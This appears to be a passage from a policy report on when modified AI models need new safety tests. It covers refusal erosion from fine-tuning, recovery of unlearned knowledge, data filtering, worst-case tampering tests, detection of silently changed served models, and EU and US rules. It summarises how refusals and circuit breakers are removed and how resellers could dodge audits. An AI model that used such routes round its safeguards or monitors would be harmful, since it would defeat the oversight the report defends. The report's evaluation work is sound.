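The researchers also used a second judge, which recorded whether the model complied with the request. When Llama 1B was fine-tuned on general instructions, Llama Guard rated fewer answers harmful as training went on, while the second judge rated more of them compliant. Both results could be correct, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with a warning and some harmless general information, which a count of refusals would treat as a failure.

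These results are closer to those of Guo and colleagues than the headline figures suggest, though they look much milder. The Canadian team used only LoRA adapters, which did little harm to refusals in Guo and colleagues' study when the training set was small. It also chose training settings that worked well for the task, as a real customer would. Guo and colleagues got their most alarming figures by changing all the weights, which badly damaged Llama's general knowledge. They too used a language model to grade the answers, and it may have marked some incoherent replies as unsafe.

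To avoid such mistakes, testers should read a sample of the answers themselves and count unusable replies separately from safe and unsafe ones. Incoherent answers aren't evidence of safety, since the same model might give a useful answer if the request were written in the format it learned during fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring coherence alongside safety, and suggest rewriting safety questions to match the fine-tuning format.

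Claims that a particular method protects refusals need equally careful testing. SafeLoRA adjusts an adapter so that it interferes less with safety training. For Llama 8B trained on school maths, the safest SafeLoRA version reduced harmful answers from 6.9 to 2.5 per cent, but also reduced accuracy from 68 to 50 per cent. For Qwen 8B trained on science questions with reasoning, SafeLoRA left the model less accurate and less safe than an ordinary adapter did.

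### What unlearning leaves in the weights

A model that has unlearned virology and one that merely refuses to discuss it may give equally useless answers, so testers need another way to tell whether the knowledge is gone. Earlier research quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it often remains. According to that research, fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, which makes them seem to have changed, and a little further training on a related task can revive them.

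A recovery test looks for this hidden knowledge by fine-tuning the unlearned model and measuring how much comes back. In the best design, evaluators train the model on some of the removed facts, then ask it about others that can't be inferred from them. If it answers those correctly more often than chance, the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) ran recovery tests on several common unlearning methods. With every method, models regained at least 88 per cent of their original accuracy on knowledge from pre-training, provided that the unlearning had not badly damaged their other abilities. Suppose unlearning lowered Larch's virology score from 38 to 10 per cent. If Larch recovered to the same extent, fine-tuning would raise the score to at least 33 per cent. Its developer might believe that Larch was 40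 points below the danger limit of 50, but a fine-tuned copy would be at most 17 points below it.

Fine-tuning can restore removed knowledge even when the person doing it isn't trying to recover it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that models tend to recover unlearned content when fine-tuned on separate, harmless data. A rule that required new tests only after training on biology could miss this.

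A recovery test can also overstate how much knowledge unlearning left behind, because fine-tuning may teach the model something new. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the material. If the same fine-tuning raises the unlearned Larch from 10 to 33 per cent and the retrained version from 10 to 14, about 19 of the 23 points probably reflect leftover knowledge. If both versions reached 33, the fine-tuning data would account for the whole gain, and the unlearning would have worked as well as never showing Larch the material.

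Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that this comparison should define the term. Let D be the full training data and F the part that the model should forget. Unlearning succeeds if

distance(unlearned model, model retrained on D without F) ≤ τ

where τ is the largest difference that the developer will accept. Training is partly random, so strictly speaking the comparison is between the ranges of models that the two procedures could produce. Researchers can measure the distance in different ways, for example by comparing the models' behaviour on a set of prompts, but the retrained model is always the standard.

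By this definition, a score of zero can be a sign of failure, because a retrained model may still answer some questions about the forgotten topic by drawing on related knowledge. A model can also score zero by refusing every question without having forgotten anything. Of the benchmarks that Yoon and colleagues review, TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, MUSE does so for only some of its measures, and RWKU and WMDP have no retrained model. On WMDP, which covers hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, any fall in correct answers counts as success, even one that Yoon and colleagues would call suppression.

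The definition is hard to apply to dangerous knowledge because retraining a large model just for comparison would cost far too much, and "dangerous virology" does not correspond to an exact list of documents. But a safety evaluator only needs to know how much a modified copy can do, whether it retained the material or relearned it, and a recovery test measures that directly. The comparison with a retrained model is more useful to researchers who want to know whether an unlearning method works, and they can make it on small models.

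Newer unlearning methods may hold up better. In a test on Llama 2, the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted recovery better than three older ones, though not as well as retraining. Yoon and colleagues cite research in which quantisation, without any fine-tuning, revealed supposedly forgotten information. A hosting company that compresses an unlearned model this way should therefore repeat the tests for the knowledge that the developer tried to remove.

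### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered data, a more expensive approach. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version discarded everything flagged, about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training compute. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

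The researchers used WMDP's biology questions to test what the models had learned. Anyone who always chose the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options together. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

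The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the hazardous topics. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after pre-training. Harmless fine-tuning did not raise their scores on the hazardous questions either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal calculations on dangerous topics.

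This is the best result for any of the three approaches, but it shows only that filtering can defeat small-scale tampering. The fine-tuning text amounted to about 0.06 per cent of the tokens in pre-training, and each run took about 17 hours on two chips. A well-funded group could train for much longer. The models were also small, and the tests measured knowledge of facts. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

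A more immediate weakness is that someone can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the help of a particular passage, and the filtered models did well when given that passage. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, but every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

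The paper points out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model's help. That is less reassuring if the model can search thousands of papers and explain what it finds. For re-verification, a filtered model's low score without documents is no longer a reliable guide once the model gets a search tool, even if its weights haven't changed.

Filtering less thoroughly may achieve very little. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared two OpenAI models of similar general ability, gpt-oss and o4-mini. For gpt-oss, whose weights were published in August 2025, OpenAI had filtered the pre-training data for hazardous content and cut several biology data sets by about half. It had not cut o4-mini's biology data in this way. The two models did about equally well in biology, so the cut had no substantial effect.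 This is consistent with the success of the stricter filters, because if a fact appears in 100 documents, halving the collection still leaves about 50 chances to learn it.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that hosts its own model can repair weakened refusals or restore a filter when it discovers a problem, but it can't recall weights it has published. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes testing before release more important.

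Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a modified copy could become. Wallace and colleagues acted as an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made a version that almost never refused, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They kept the weights of these versions private.

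One biology test asked for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the modified copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Anyone relying on the released model's score would have concluded that it had no ability in this area. The copy still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though it had been trained specifically for that task.

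Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and better use of a web browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused those tests and browsing was rarely useful. On professional-level hacking challenges, the modified copy's small gain was within the margin of error. No model, modified or not, could break into the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon, which brief training on hacking did not fix.

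Overall, the modified copies scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be under its "High" threshold in both areas. In biology tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the modified copies were about level with o3. OpenAI also found that existing open-weight models were nearly as capable as the modified copies in biology. It concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little to the risk, and these results contributed to its decision to publish.

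Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to give the rival open models the same malicious training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But they may have underestimated its absolute ability, because they had limited training data, used fairly simple tools, and did not try further pre-training on the biology texts that OpenAI had left out.

Comparing a new model only with those already available also lets risk build up over time. According to the paper, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly more capable than the last. Risk built up in the same way over Larch's four small updates when testers compared each version only with the one before. A fixed limit on what a modified copy can do would avoid this problem.

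*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats worst-case fine-tuning as necessary before any open-weight release, and ordinary test scores as a lower bound on what the model could do if misused. Under the framework, developers should consider the whole range of versions that other people might make, including quantised, distilled and merged ones. It notes that current safeguards built into the weights typically fail in at least one of these versions.

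Developers can't test every possible version of a model, but they can easily foresee some modifications. People will remove refusals, fine-tune the model on specialist material, and connect it to tools and documents. If the developer used unlearning, someone may try to reverse it. For Larch, adding a search engine and a code runner raised the virology score from 38 to 52, above the danger limit of 50. A developer that planned to publish Larch's weights would have to count that as a failed test, even though the weights alone scored below the limit.

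The developer also needs a safety buffer for techniques that don't exist yet, because it can't recall a model after publishing it. If later tests show that the model has become more dangerous, the results can still help governments and companies prepare for misuse and help the developer decide whether to publish its next model.

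## Checking from outside whether the served model is the one that was tested

A developer that keeps its weights private can retrain, compress or replace a model without outsiders seeing it. Regulators and customers usually see only a product name and the model's answers. If the law required a new evaluation after any five-point gain in virology, they would have to trust the developer to measure and report the gain. A developer that did neither would face no consequences, and people would go on citing its old safety report for a model it no longer described.

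### One name, many versions

The name that a customer's software uses to request a model is often an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases in about nineteen months, from V2-0517 in May 2024 to V3.2 in December 2025. A company that used the name got each new release without changing its own code. Some of the differences between releases were large. The March 2025 update, for example, raised the score on a set of competition maths problems from 39.6 to 59.4.

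DeepSeek announced that the name would stop working in July 2026, but it has also changed the models behind newer names. On 31 July, it gave the model behind "deepseek-v4-flash" new post-training and kept the name. In September, it retired that model and temporarily sent requests for it to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. By DeepSeek's figures, the retired model scored 76.7 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, and V4.1 Flash scored 88.1. In October, DeepSeek upgraded the model behind "deepseek-flash" and published results on eleven benchmarks, none for cybersecurity.

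DeepSeek at least documented these changes. Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it affects users without any such notice.

### What developers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and seven hosting companies to find out how much outsiders can learn. They scored the developers on 29 questions covering topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

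The average is hard to interpret because a developer can earn points for announcing model retirements well in advance without making its safety tests easier to trace. The answers to individual questions are more useful.

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version number or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of a fixed version that customers can request | 5 |
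| A list of the versions that aliases currently refer to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the fixed version tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to match a served response to a safety evaluation | 0 |

Most of these developers publish results from serious safety tests, but outsiders can't connect those results to a particular served model. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report does not specify which snapshot produced the results.

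Anthropic was the only developer to name a fixed tested version, though it did so only partly. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest figure is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means not every figure describes the released model.

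Changelogs give outsiders little help. Eight of the nine developers publish one, but only two point out changes relevant to safety. The changelogs cover new models and prices much better. For instance, the 30 July 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) covers price cuts and a faster mode.

Results from one service may not apply to another that offers the same model. By default, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter that OpenAI's own service does not have. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses. None of the seven developers that also run a chatbot disclose which snapshot the chatbot uses.

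One of the study's two authors assigned all the scores. The other checked the evidence behind them but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The study relied on public documents and ordinary customer access, so a zero means only that the researchers could not find the information. The developer may still keep careful internal records.

### Comparing a served model with a reference copy

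If a developer has published a model's weights, outsiders can run their own copy and compare its answers with those of a hosting company. A single pair of answers proves little, because the same model may answer differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers at once:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia passages for the model to continue.
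2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the reference copy and ten from the service, with the same settings.
3. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. Do this for pairs from the reference copy, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs with one answer from each.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sources from the average share of matching positions in each kind of pair.
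5. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate the distance, many times over. If random groups are rarely as far apart as the real ones, conclude that the service differs from the reference copy.

If R is the average match within the reference answers, S the average within the served answers, and M the average for mixed pairs, the distance is

R + S − 2M

Suppose two reference answers match at 40 per cent of positions on average, two served answers at 50 per cent, and a reference answer and a served answer at 38 per cent. The distance is 0.40 + 0.50 − (2 × 0.38), or 0.14. If the same model produced both sets of answers, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

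With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across several kinds of quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It detected the rounding of weights from 32 bits to 16 much less often. The test compares how often each token appears at each position, but not which tokens appear together. Two models could therefore produce different sentences and still have a distance of zero, if each token appeared equally often at each position.

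Fine-tuning a model on one subject can detectably change what it writes about another. When a small Llama model was fine-tuned for one pass on 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each of them one Llama model offered by one company. They flagged 11, even though they counted only endpoints whose outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. One company's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. The test can't identify the cause of a difference, which could be quantisation, a watermark or a mistake in the settings. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang, a co-author, co-founded that company. The paper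 discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Cheaper tests for frequent monitoring

Outsiders have no reference copy of a private model such as GPT-5, but they can save its answers on one date and compare them with later answers. This shows whether the service has changed since the first date, but not whether it was serving the evaluated model then.

Updates can happen at any time, so a monitor has to run often and each check has to be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that sends a service the letter "x" and requests one token in return. Some services also report the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These log probabilities fluctuate slightly because of the hardware, so the researchers average them over ten requests and compare the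 averages from different dates.

The method had an AUC of 0.915 on 290 altered versions of five small models. AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. Most of the changes were subtle, and model equality testing had an AUC of only 0.67 on them. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year with this method and $146 with model equality testing.

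The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An hourly test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would produce about 440 false alarms a year for each unchanged endpoint, so they flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, and none among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius acknowledged making changes regularly.

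Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reported these probabilities. Small LoRA adapters were also hard to detect, because with the same training settings they altered the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning did. The method also cannot tell a change of model from a change of hardware. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks of those models impossible there.

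Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar accuracy from the answers alone. They look for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to start the model's answer. With randomness set to zero, a model normally gives the same word every time, but near a tie, tiny numerical differences can change which word it gives. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model always gives the same word.

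To find such prompts, the researchers send a service many short inputs three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five of these prompts, and each later check takes only three answers per prompt. If both words are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, and does so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

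In laboratory tests, this method had an AUC of 0.9, or 0.87 for models altered by a single step of fine-tuning. It found eight lasting changes over 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. Some endpoints have no suitable prompts, and the method fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first word.

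### Resellers and mixed traffic

Some customers buy access through a reseller, which could save money by supplying a cheaper model than the one advertised. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, check for this by asking a service to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Even when asked to choose at random, models pick some options more often than others, and these options differ from model to model. The test sends five such questions 50 times each and compares the pattern of answers with 1,000 reference answers per question from a trusted source.

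The researchers tried this on every pairing of 16 current models. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5 per cent of decisions were correct, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. These figures are for replacing one model with another, which is much easier to detect than a light fine-tune. Changing the service's standing instructions or other settings could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same.

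The test is less sensitive when only some requests are misrouted. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose a model chooses the number 7 in 60 per cent of its answers and a substitute does so in 10 per cent. If 16 per cent of requests go to the substitute, the overall rate falls only to 52 per cent. With 50 answers, the standard error is about 7 points, so a fall of 8 points could easily be chance. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 300 answers to that question. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

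Passing a model equality test is weak evidence that a service is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to three unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as certification, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

### Does the change matter?

A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect many harmless changes. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits may trigger an alarm even if the model's answers are just as good. But a dangerous change outside the weights may not change the answers to ordinary prompts at all. The table shows what a sensitive test would probably find after several changes to Larch if it used only ordinary prompts.

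| Change to Larch | Probable test result | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | Change detected | Probably small |
| All weights fine-tuned on biology papers | Change detected | Virology score rises from 38 to 46 per cent |
| The same gain from a small LoRA adapter | Change possibly missed | Virology score rises from 38 to 46 per cent |
| Filter switched off | No change detected | Harmful answers reaching users rise from 3 to 30 per 1,000 requests |

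The size of a statistical difference is also a poor guide to its importance. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the statistical distance between two versions of a model explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Some pairs were a large distance apart but had similar accuracy because both versions got nearly everything wrong, one with faulty code and the other with nonsense.

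A monitor used as a first check before fuller safety tests should include some prompts that test safety. Model equality testing works with any prompts, so testers could use virology questions to look for a narrow gain in capability and harmful requests to detect a missing filter. Two of the four prompt sets in *Real Money, Fake Models* were collections of harmful requests.

### What a fixed name or a hash proves

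A provider that offers a fixed version name promises to keep serving the same snapshot under that name. This makes monitoring more informative, because a lasting change in behaviour under a fixed name suggests that something is wrong, whereas a change under an alias may be an ordinary upgrade. The log-probability monitor found no change in OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" between June and December 2025, which is some evidence that OpenAI kept this promise. But the provider fills in the model name returned with each answer, and nothing in the response proves which weights, standing instructions or filters produced the answer.

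A content hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one weight produces a different code, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash during a test, and a customer can later request the version with that hash. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample, but Replicate's example shows the practice is feasible.

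Anyone with a published model's file can check that its hash is correct. A customer of a hosting company still has to trust that the server ran the file with that hash. A hash also covers only the data it was computed from, so a hash of the weights would stay the same if the host switched off a filter. Harmless and dangerous changes both produce a new hash, so hashes can't be used to decide which updates need new tests.

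Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a particular answer came from a particular model. Chauvin and colleagues noted in 2025 that one such system took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. A newer method is much faster but also needs the provider's cooperation.

For private models, evaluators could take the cheaper option of saving a behavioural fingerprint during the safety tests. Collecting the 5,000 reference answers for the multiple-choice method cost between 6 and 96 cents per model. Evaluators could later compare the public service's answers with these, as long as they used the same settings and kept some of the questions secret. A match would connect the served model to the evaluation more directly than a product name does, though it would not prove that the weights were identical.

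### Contracts that restrict testing

Outside testers may also need the provider's permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. Cohere's terms prohibit it explicitly, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI instead prohibit using their services to build competing products. It is unclear whether these clauses would cover an academic safety test, and that uncertainty alone may discourage researchers. Good documentation does not always come with openness to outside testing, since Cohere had the highest percentage score of the nine once questions that did not apply to it were left out.

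In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. This dispute between rivals is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Still, an hourly monitor depends on an account that the provider can close. The legal protection that Abraham and Bucknall propose for good-faith testing would be much more useful if it also prevented providers from closing testers' accounts.

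## What laws and developers require after an update, and what has been done

Outsiders can rarely prove that a company has changed a private model, so whether anyone tests an update depends mostly on what the developer must do or has promised to do. The European Union has written the most detailed rules.

### What the EU code requires

The AI Act gives little detail on how providers of systemic-risk models should evaluate them and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, sets out one way to comply. According to CSET (2025), regulators will presume that a company following the code also complies with the Act, which is a strong incentive to sign. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI expressed support that month, while Meta said it would not sign.

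Measure 1.2 of the code describes two levels of testing. Developers run lighter tests, which can be fully automated, throughout a model's life. They choose their own trigger points for these tests but have to describe and justify them in their safety frameworks. A trigger point can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computing power each answer gets, or which tools the model can use. If the results are worrying, the developer has to investigate further, if necessary by repeating the full risk assessment.

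METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what a developer might write. Its imaginary company runs lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets more teams use it. These triggers would cover both of Larch's fine-tunes and the addition of a search engine, but none clearly covers switching off the filter. The draft leaves a blank where the company should justify its choices, and METR does not claim that following it would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

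In the full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and assesses the risks again. The developer must complete a full assessment before first releasing the model, and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Measure 7.6 lists examples of such grounds, including further post-training, new tools, more computing power per answer and serious incidents. Better evaluation methods can also be grounds, so a new assessment may be due even if the model hasn't changed.

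This rule is much broader than the one-third compute threshold. But it applies only to providers, so it does not cover a downstream modifier who stays below that threshold.

When the developer changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update its report before putting the changed version on the market. When something else prompts the assessment, such as an incident, it has "a reasonable amount of time". It can reuse the parts of the earlier assessment that still hold. The developer then has five business days to give the updated report to the AI Office. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days if it immediately provides an interim version that explains why it accepts the risks. The AI Office therefore does not approve updates in advance, and may receive the full report after customers have started using the new version.

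The code sets no number for a "material" change, but each developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, that is grounds for a new assessment. Larch's developer could, for example, name a virology score of 45 or a refusal rate below 95 per cent. This would be a capability-change threshold based on the model's own margin, which makes more sense than one figure for every model. The weakness is that the developer chooses the conditions and decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET points out, however, that the developer must define acceptable risk in advance, so it cannot easily relax its standards just before a release.

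Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will be on the market within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Because the comparison is with the last report, developers cannot skip an update just because each of several changes was small. The six-month rule does not cover older, cheaper models, though these may have far more users than the developer's best one.

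### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

The code lets developers do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been through the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out. The developer also has to know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards to make a comparison. Under Appendix 2.2, the new model then qualifies for a particular risk if it meets these conditions:

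- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
- On lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous skill, all its scores are no higher than those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer can disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

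The condition on scores needs some allowance for error, but the code does not define "negligible". If a developer compared a model with an identical copy on ten independent tests, the copy would have an even chance of scoring higher on each test, ignoring ties. The chance that it scored higher on none of them would be about 1 in 1,000.

The code partly makes up for this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement error. The most sensible way to apply that requirement is with an equivalence test, which makes the exemption harder to get when the evaluation is small and noisy.

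The word "known" is another weak point. Larch's customer-service version scores the same as the original in virology, so it might meet the benchmark condition. Its much lower refusal rate should disqualify it, but a developer that never measured refusals would not know about the drop.

The rule for choosing a reference model helps prevent gradual drift. A model that qualified through the exemption has not been through the full process, so it apparently can't serve as the reference for the next model. The developer has to keep comparing new versions with one that it fully assessed. However, models that were on the market before July 2025 can serve as references without having been through the code's process. If a reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or do the work it skipped.

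### Who decides whether a change is substantial

Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, an unplanned change is a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. The Act gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, but sets no threshold for how much behaviour must change. Choi and colleagues note that a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Under a 2026 amendment, the main duties for these systems apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

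California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it sets no figure for a substantial modification. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, builds on California's approach, so developers will probably have to make a similar judgement there.

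According to Choi and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer states which modifications it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and which results each new version must achieve. It can then make those changes without applying to the FDA again. If a modification fails its criteria, the FDA recommends in non-binding guidance that the manufacturer record the failure and not use the new version.

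| Rule | What calls for new work | Numerical limit on the change | Who makes the first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The case for accepting the risks no longer holds, or six months pass | None for the size of the change | Developer |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change affects compliance or alters the purpose | None | Provider |
| SB 53 | Deployment of a substantially modified model | None | Developer, using criteria it has published |
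| FDA change plan | A change goes beyond the authorised plan | Each plan sets its own criteria | Manufacturer proposes them and the FDA authorises them |

Of the four, only the FDA plan has a regulator agree to specific acceptance criteria before the change. The other rules are more flexible, which is useful when models change unexpectedly. But under them, a developer that wants to release an update quickly also decides whether the update is large enough to justify a delay.

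### Can a regulator approve changes in advance?

Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers will soon be able to prove in advance how far fine-tuning can change a model, because nobody can generally predict what a neural network will learn from data they have not yet seen.

This is a strong objection to exempting future fine-tunes from testing, but a much weaker one to an FDA-style plan. Under such a plan, the manufacturer agrees on the test in advance, makes the change, and keeps the old version if the new one fails, so it does not have to predict the result of each change.

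A plan for Larch could allow monthly fine-tuning on customer-service conversations, but no biology data or new tools. The developer would have to show that each new version's true virology score is below 45 and that its refusal rate is at least 95 per cent. At a refusal rate of 95 per cent, if the filter still stopped 90 per cent of harmful answers, five in every 1,000 harmful requests would get a harmful answer, compared with three for the original model. The developer would need about 630 harmful requests to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the refusal rate is at least 95 per cent, assuming the true rate is still 97 per cent and the test is one-sided at the 5 per cent level. Automated grading would make a test of that size manageable.

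The plan would also have to limit repeated attempts. Suppose the test passes an unsafe version 5 per cent of the time. If the developer retrains and submits ten unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. Choi and colleagues recommend confirming the chosen version on data not used to choose it. They would also record every failed run, because a customer who sees only the successful version cannot tell how often the training goes wrong.

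The most serious difficulty is deciding what to test. A medical device has an intended purpose, such as finding tumours in scans, and the acceptance criteria can be based on it. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no such purpose. A new version of Larch could pass every virology and refusal test and still have become better at hacking or manipulating people. Advance approval is therefore most plausible for narrow, repetitive updates, with a full assessment at regular intervals to look for unforeseen changes.

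The EU code already contains part of what such a plan would need. Developers must tell the AI Office which techniques they plan to use in developing the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. They also state the conditions that would undermine their safety case. If the AI Office agreed on tests for those expected changes, the result would be close to an FDA-style plan. However, the code does not let developers skip an assessment on this basis.

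### The developers' own rules

Developers have mostly replaced their earlier numerical triggers for re-testing with judgements about whether a model is more capable or more dangerous.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, whether or not they have changed, and some models used only inside the company. Anthropic does not have to produce a Risk Report for each new release, but between reports it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It does the same within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy does not define "significantly"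 numerically.

The rule for public releases would miss some of the changes described earlier. A mid-sized model could become much better at virology without overtaking Anthropic's best model, and fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals without making it more capable. The next Risk Report should cover both, but it could be months away. Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards in line with its last Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next one. In separate documents, Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

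OpenAI's approach relies more on frequent automated testing. In explaining the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". A rule that required re-testing only after large training runs would miss such improvements. OpenAI therefore built automated tests that could keep up with more frequent changes, and combined them with "deep dives" led by experts. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, OpenAI planned to use the deep dives less often and to treat any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

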